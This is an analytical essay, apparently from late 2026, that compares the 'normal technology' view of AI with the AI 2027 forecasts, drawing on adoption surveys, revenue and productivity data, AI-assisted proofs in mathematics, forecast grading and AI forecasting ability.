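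AI adoption at work is "widespread but shallow", according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Its survey asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but in only one out of six do more than 70% use it. No single task has an adoption rate above 70%. A St. Louis Fed column on the same data, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that for less than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it.

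Two people with the same job often differ in whether they use AI. The models' capability can't explain the difference, since both people have access to the same models. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn AI for some obvious purpose and then extend it to other tasks. In their data, experienced users use AI for more tasks, and people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If this explanation is right, workers will keep extending AI to more tasks for years even if the models stop improving. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of early adoption.

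The researchers also found that clerical and administrative staff use AI less than one would expect from their tasks. The reasons may include modest technical skills and rules on compliance and data privacy. Use is lowest in manual work and personal services, where liability may discourage it in jobs that involve care or safety. The normal technology thesis predicts external limits of this sort, although the survey does not show how much each one matters.

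### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In 2023, only 3.8% had (U.S. Census Bureau, 2023, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*). By late 2025, about 10% had.

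In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, so a furniture maker would count if its accountant used a chatbot. The result jumped to 17.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* records a steady rise from there to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Later that month, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many respondents.

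A chart running from 3.8% to 25% would therefore exaggerate the growth, but adoption still rose quickly in each period when the question's wording stayed the same. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption grew by 68% under the original question in the year to September 2025, and by about 42% under the broader question in the eleven months to October 2026.

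Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI, after overestimating its growth at first, as one would expect with a new technology. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, as TechInformed reported from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

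About three quarters of American firms still say that they don't use AI. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, which can make diffusion look slower than it is because large firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI at the turn of 2026, but that those firms had 32% of all employees.

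Adoption rates for the same months are much higher in other surveys. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, compares three estimates that Allen collected for the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used it for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives put adoption at about 78%. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so a large company's whole workforce counts toward adoption if its executive reports any use of AI.

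Surveys of executives can also count very light use as adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a 40-hour week that would be just under 4% of working time, close to the figure from the survey of American workers.

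### Money

Payment data have an advantage over surveys, because people who exaggerate their AI use to an interviewer have no reason to pay for it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from Ramp, which can see what its business customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of these customers paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, counting any payment during the month.

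Ramp's index is more than twice the Census Bureau's figure, even though it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers are probably more inclined than the average firm to try new software, which would explain the gap. Adoption varies widely by industry. Information companies have had the highest rate since 2023, finance and insurance are close behind, and construction, hotels and restaurants have the lowest rates.

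AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Even fast growth in the share of firms using AI, or in the number of users, can account for at most a small part of that increase.

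Some of the increase reflects competition. In Ramp's data, businesses moved towards Anthropic in early 2026, and it became the provider that most of them paid for. The share that paid OpenAI had levelled off after rising through most of 2025, and Fortune wrote in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was reportedly stagnating. Anthropic's growth therefore overstates the growth of the whole market. Its quarter-on-quarter growth also slowed, from about 144% to about 47%, though 47% in three months would be extraordinary for almost any other company.

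The most likely explanation for the rest is that a minority of customers now spend far more than before. Providers charge businesses by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so an agent that works for hours costs much more than a short chat. If so, revenue reflects use that the hours survey misses. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. A company might spend heavily on agents because they are useful, or because its managers are afraid of being left behind.

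Of the four measures, revenue most strongly supports the claim that AI has spread abnormally fast, and the share of working hours supports it least. These findings are consistent if most people use AI lightly while a small group uses it very heavily. Whether that counts as fast diffusion depends on whether the behaviour of the majority or of the heavy users matters more.

### Who sets the pace?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" that AI is being adopted at unprecedented speed. They think people who believe this usually confuse deployment with diffusion. They criticize a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. They object that a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day, and that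 Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. They add that Threads grew just as quickly and then turned out to be "something of a dud".

They are right that two months is too short a time for anyone to rebuild a workflow. They also wrote that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after the curious had tried it, with users only rising from 100 million to 200 million a year later. That slowdown was real but temporary. By October 2025, a month after the guide came out, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

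Their best evidence concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people had access to better AI and did not choose it. The models had been deployed without diffusing, which shows why the number of users is a poor guide to how people use a technology.

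In GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had the system choose between models automatically, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor this dramatically increased the use of thinking models. The obstacle had been a menu, and OpenAI removed it without users having to learn anything. Better products will remove some other barriers to adoption in this way, but reorganising a hospital takes much more than improving the answers in a chat window.

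Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, uses figures on several professions to support the claim that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Alexander, a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In his experience, colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything, and no hospital committee has to approve this. The reply also cites one survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

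Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but partly for low-risk work such as transcription. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. The 76% and 12% figures are hard to reconcile as descriptions of ordinary medical practice in roughly the same period. The two surveys probably differed in whom they asked and what they counted as a clinical decision. Neither figure is strong evidence until someone asks the same doctors the same question over several years.

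Some evidence supports the claim that staff bypass their employers. Nearly half of US employees use AI tools that their workplace has banned, according to a news report cited in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. But employers also seem to matter a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared adoption in Europe and the United States and found it closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage AI use. If workers could ignore their employers, encouragement should make little difference. The link may partly run the other way, since firms with keen employees have more reason to encourage them. Still, it suggests that staff can bring AI into a workplace without their employer's support, but that its use does not spread very far that way.

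Alexander also argues that hours of use are the wrong measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has transformed shopping. A government could get a tariff policy from one short chatbot session. Some journalists suspected this had happened with the US tariffs of April 2025, though the government denied it. Alexander suggests that what users are willing to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. By that measure, the revenue figures of 2026 support the reply better than any evidence available when Alexander wrote it.

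The two sides are partly answering different questions. National productivity depends on what millions of ordinary workers do, so average hours of AI use matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on that. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires fast adoption only by AI laboratories, the government and the military, so slow adoption by restaurants makes little difference to it.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, argued in a November 2026 talk to historians that even the broad pattern of AI adoption so far is "totally normal, and boring even" (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). Drawing on a century of research in sociology and related fields, Vinsel describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. In this account, hype encourages experiments, and a few early adopters show others what is possible. The others keep the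 tools that work for them and forget the rest. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. When a manager imposes AI on employees, the manager is the real adopter.

This is a persuasive description of how adoption works, and it fits the finding that people who learn AI for one task extend it to others. Vinsel acknowledges that the tools have already proved useful in historical research. But we can infer little about speed from this description, because the same process of imitation and learning could take forty years with electric motors and five with software that is free to try. Vinsel's case is therefore stronger against the idea that AI overcomes all human hesitation than against the idea that it is spreading at record speed.

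Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption feels faster than it is because each new capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually, as prices fell and they gained experience at work or at a friend's house. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that removing the delay in deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". Both sides therefore accept some acceleration but disagree about how much.

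### Growth and productivity

If AI were transforming the economy, the effect might show up in the national accounts. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country. Axios attributed the government's upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the construction of AI infrastructure.

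This kind of investment shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that AI has made anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds the same amount to output whether or not its owners later find customers. Part of the growth figure therefore measures the cost of preparing for AI rather than its effects.

Productivity data come closer to measuring AI's effects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so it is not evidence of a surge.

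The calculation from working hours suggests why. The 1.3% gain is AI's total effect since its introduction, and only the increase in that gain each year adds to annual growth. Between 2024 and August 2026, the share of hours with AI rose by 1.2 points. A quarter of that is 0.3 points, or about 0.15 points of extra productivity growth a year. Using the higher May figure instead gives about 0.3 points a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody could identify an effect of this size from a single year's figure.

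Firms also report little change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had changed their total employment, and 95.7% reported no change, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Most of those firms did not use AI at all, so the result mainly reflects low adoption rather than AI's effect on the firms that use it.

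Earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, also took decades to raise productivity. Narayanan gives the internet as a second example in his slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the start, yet he considers its effect on productivity small. If AI followed the same course, one would expect modest growth in 2026.

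Unremarkable productivity growth in 2026 would also be expected if AI were about to break with precedent, because *AI 2027* predicts no dramatic effect on the wider economy before strong AGI either. Suppose a reader gives such growth a probability of 90% under the normal technology thesis and 85% under the break-with-precedent view. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so a reader who had put the chance of a break at 25% would lower it to 24%.

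A productivity surge would have been more informative, but only if it came soon and AI clearly caused it, because electrification eventually produced one too. The executives do not expect a surge. On average, they predict that AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

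## Have AI capabilities jumped, and whose forecasts came closer?

AI capabilities grew unusually fast in 2026, although American productivity grew at an ordinary rate. In the autumn, AI systems helped settle mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, and in one case since 1859. Almost no forecaster expected this so soon.

### Progress on a combined scale

A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything on it correctly, so no single test can track progress for long. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* reported that week that the model had scored 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI's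 GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score days later.

The index's points have no natural meaning, but revenue gives a rough idea of their size. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, notes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. In August the group put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 165 by early November. A score of 174 was about nine points higher, or about seven months of progress at the same rate.

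The real jump may have been smaller. The group used 161 to calibrate a forecasting model, and the best system of the time may have scored higher. One strong release can also be temporarily above the trend, although this is less likely when two companies reach the same level in the same month.

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's announcement, though it used tools. Both sides of the dispute had named the exam in Asterisk among the benchmarks that AI might saturate by 2027 or 2028, so the result does little to show whose forecasts were closer.

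### Three results in mathematics

In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first "somewhat famous" problem that such a model resolved. Three much more important results followed in the autumn.

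The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can ever break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

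How much people contributed is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, who relied heavily on AI, released a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without outside force.

The second result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of the theory of how hard problems are for computers. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, and must say whether any combination meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods need fewer, but the hypothesis said that the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*:

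number of steps ≥ 2^(δn), for some fixed δ greater than zero

The new algorithms need only 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. The question of whether P equals NP remains open.

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation ten days earlier, with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

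The Riemann hypothesis, the third and most famous of these problems, is about prime numbers. A smooth formula approximates the number of primes below any number *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a tight limit on the formula's error, roughly √x × log x. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof.

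Alpöge played a large part in the discovery. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began in a simpler setting and then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. No readable version of the proof exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

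Meanwhile, mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI. The AI-assisted proof would then be less of a milestone, but this would be little evidence against the models' ability.

### Does this count as independent discovery?

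In November 2025, both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, they were wrong within a year. The clearest case is the 3-SAT algorithm. People built the model and presumably chose the problem, but a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a topic can still make an independent discovery. The Riemann proof is weak evidence because a gifted mathematician steered the work, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is weak evidence because the origin of the idea behind it is disputed.

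On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to a much wider range of problems than the famous ones, which companies might single out for enormous spending. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines these solutions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. It said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases. The others were general proofs.

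By this count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. The success rate is low, but experts had left these problems open, and the attempts were cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much, all the attempts together cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to judge how much help the model had with the rest.

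Epoch AI has since built a test that controls for some of this. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each system must prove or disprove them in Lean on a fixed budget, so a company can't raise its score by using more computing power or publish only its successes.

The failed expectation counts against both teams, but probably more against Narayanan and Kapoor. The *AI 2027* team had agreed to it "only barely", because they considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that the *AI 2027* team gave AI a 20% chance of making an independent discovery in any science before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so a reader who started with a 25% probability of a break with precedent would raise it to 57%.

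### An advantage in checkable work

In July 2026, Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI creativity lags far behind human creativity, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. To him, language models seemed "nowhere close" to the famous eureka moments in which someone finds a surprising connection between unrelated fields. He suggested that people build their ideas from a small number of very basic concepts and can improve these mental representations while working on a problem, for example by sleeping on it, which existing AI systems cannot do. He presented all of this as hypotheses that still needed testing.

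Four months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the problem partly because a proof would seem to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Such a discovery would closely resemble Narayanan's description of a eureka moment. However, nobody yet understands the proof's 17 million lines well enough to say whether they contain one and, if so, whether it came from Claude or Alpöge.

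The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to reconcile with Narayanan's view. People simplified the AI's proof within days, which suggests that it contained an idea they could grasp. They would have struggled to simplify a proof that relied on checking an enormous number of cases.

Narayanan had already given his best reply in the same talk, when he said that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at other tasks. Proofs in Lean are an extreme case. The computer accepts or rejects each attempt quickly and at little cost, so a model can make a vast number of attempts, keep those that work and learn from them. Mathematics therefore resembles AlphaZero's chess much more than Waymo's driving, and the normal technology thesis would lead one to expect rapid progress in it.

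Evidence from software supports this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the lengths of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. When tasks were easy and cheap to check, AI could complete ones about 20 times longer than it could in a standard test suite. The author had expected them to be only about four times longer.

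So the reply is a good one, but it undermines part of Narayanan's argument about creativity, which he called "the epitome of an unverifiable task". Finding a proof often takes imagination, even though checking it is mechanical. AI can now reach results that used to require human creativity, at least where a machine can check whether an attempt succeeded. Narayanan's claim remains plausible for work such as choosing which questions to ask or judging whether a theory is illuminating, and people chose most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

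The reply also weakens the evidence for a break with precedent. Suppose that, because proofs can be checked, Narayanan and Kapoor would have given AI a 15% chance of independent discovery in mathematics, compared with the *AI 2027* team's 30%. The ratio between the two forecasts then falls from 4 to 2, and the reader who began at 25% ends at 40% instead of 57%.

Much then depends on how many other kinds of work are checkable. Narayanan accepts that the speed and efficiency of AI models are checkable, and that AI could soon improve them greatly. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Narayanan had told Cotra that an agent dependable enough to plan a wedding would change his mind.

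### Can the thesis ignore capability jumps?

Narayanan and Kapoor discount breakthroughs because they think the barriers to economic change lie outside the models. In the July talk, Narayanan agreed that AGI already exists if it means AI that could do a wide range of economically valuable work. He said AI's economic potential is "not gated by capability". He thinks organisations would gradually remove the barriers to using models over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving, and that better models would not speed this up much.

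On 9 October, three days after OpenAI's mass release, Narayanan defended this outlook in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Klein had invited him to argue that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map for dealing with it. The title expresses the main idea of the thesis, that greater intelligence does not by itself give an AI greater influence over the world.

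The mathematical results fit this so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results in OpenAI's release. He thinks critics who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics works, since advances in it eventually lead to advances in science and technology. In his view, once mathematicians understand the ideas in these papers, they could use them to do new things, some of which would have practical value.

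This is the kind of long causal chain Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and human understanding is one of its slow steps. Narayanan predicts that science will need specialists who extract human understanding from AI's solutions, and the Riemann proof would need many of them. But Aaronson also mentions the shortcut of letting AI models do the understanding and applying too, which would remove this slow step if they were capable of it.

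theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a September essay, argues that the whole dispute comes down to capability. Suppose that AI can do everything better than people, and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. AI would then take the existing jobs and also any new ones that it created. People who compare AI to the car overlook this, because a car can't do the new jobs that cars create.

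The argument is valid, but it includes no timeline. The assumption that the better worker gets the job leaves out diffusion, the step that Narayanan and Kapoor think takes decades. They also expect that AI will eventually be able to automate most cognitive tasks, as machines did with physical ones, though they think people would still have plenty to do, such as controlling the AI. The essay therefore shows why continued progress matters, but it doesn't show that the effects would be fast.

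How much a jump in capabilities matters depends on which barriers it removes. Proving another hundred theorems would not shorten a clinical trial or change a law that requires a doctor's signature. But Narayanan's list of barriers also includes reliability and the unwritten knowledge of professions such as medicine and law. A model that learned on the job as quickly as a good trainee could pick up that knowledge, which would show that the barrier was a missing capability rather than something external to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably ignore any single jump in test scores or mathematics, but they could not ignore a series of jumps that included learning on the job.

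### How *AI 2027* scored

The *AI 2027* scenario made many dated, numerical predictions, which its authors have graded twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, the numerical measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including that agents would impress people in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks.

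AI 2027's least accurate benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain over 72%. Its revenue forecast was closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.

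A critic writing in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. The criticism is serious because uplift drives everything that happens later in the scenario. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and revenue does depend on whether AI is useful to someone.

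The second grading, in the August 2026 update, put the pace at 70% to 90%. The grade improved partly because the authors dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer counted. They judged their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be "very on-point". They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", since China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and American companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario described.

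In the scenario, the leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. The company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Forecasters who grade themselves can always find a reason to favour one measure over another, but these forecasters published enough detail for readers to disagree with them. Even at 65%, the scenario was a good guide to the following year and a half. But accurate revenue predictions do little to confirm the events that made it famous, which are set in 2027, when AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

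### Dates that moved out and back

In 2025, Kokotajlo and his coauthors pushed back their estimates of when the decisive events will happen. They have since moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's own estimates moved the same way, although the milestone he was forecasting changed along the way. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is more demanding, because it requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

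| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the change in April. Kokotajlo estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The larger shift came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five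 months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of this size by November a probability below 4%. In August, Lifland had also written that he was glad he had previously forecast a later date for automated coding than the team's model suggested. Other experts reversed their views too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many became sceptical of short timelines in 2025 and then, in early 2026, suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Forecasters need not be embarrassed by such reversals, but an estimate that moves by years in response to one report should carry wide error bars.

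The new forecast is at least easy to test, because 2027 is about to begin. But since August, the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed down, missed milestones would not prove the forecast wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has a similar problem, since caution could produce the slow change they predict.

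Some people who take the possibility seriously don't share the new dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. If one happens by then, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5, and if not, it will favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.

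### "Much like 2025"

Narayanan and Kapoor made far fewer predictions that can be checked. With 2027 a few weeks away, their prediction that it will look much like 2025 is right about ordinary life and work. Most firms still don't use AI, productivity growth is unremarkable and people still do most jobs. The prediction is wrong about the capabilities of the best models, but they had said they were not predicting capabilities.

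Narayanan and Kapoor deserve little credit for being right about this, because the *AI 2027* team also expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025. The *AI 2027* team made many more checkable predictions, and those came reasonably close. Both groups were wrong to expect no independent discovery by early 2029, and events in the autumn cast doubt on Narayanan's July remark about eureka moments.

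### What the experts expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a comparison with people who belong to neither camp. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast was 60% by 2040 and, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, 20% by 2030, and the event occurred in September 2026.

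The Brier score measures how far off such a forecast was. For an event that happens, it is

score = (1 − probability given)²

so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The forecast of 20% scores 0.64, whereas a coin-toss forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a probability of 20% should happen one time in five. But forecasters were surprised again soon afterwards. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year, according to Williams. The Riemann hypothesis fell in November, for a score of 0.81. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

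Forecasters have overestimated AI on some measures and underestimated it on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of 2025. As the AI Futures Project notes, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

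The LEAP experts may prove too optimistic about diffusion. Their median forecast was that AI would assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. In the survey by Bick and his co-authors, the share was 5.3% in August 2026 and had grown by about 14% a year since 2024. It would have to grow by about a third every year to reach 18% by the end of 2030.

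## Can AI beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. By late 2026, AI had matched the best human forecasters but had not clearly outperformed them. It had outperformed expert persuaders in written conversations, though the test most relevant to self-interest put only £1 at stake.

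### How close are people to the limit?

Both predictions rest on irreducible error, which the Brier score illustrates for forecasting. The score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. When a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 after a win and 0.49 after a loss. Over many such elections, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody with the same information can do better. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22, so near the limit even a real improvement in judgement barely changes the score.

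Better information lowers the limit. Suppose new polls show that half of these candidates have a 95% chance of winning and the other half 45%. A forecaster who uses the polls can average about 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explaining that they never meant irreducible error to be fixed. They expect better data and training to help people as well as AI. They also think forecasting is computationally simple, unlike chess, where massive calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. A trained team with fairly simple software should therefore be able to get almost everything out of the data.

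In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, since evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy. He also doubts that there is a single human level, because the best performer in a city of a million people will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools keep raising the record.

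The point about evolution doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they attribute human ability to tools and training rather than biology. The rising records are a stronger objection. If better tools keep improving human forecasts, the teams of 2025 had not reached the limit of accuracy, and AI might make the next improvement before people do. The prediction therefore holds only if people adopt each improvement about as fast as AI systems do.

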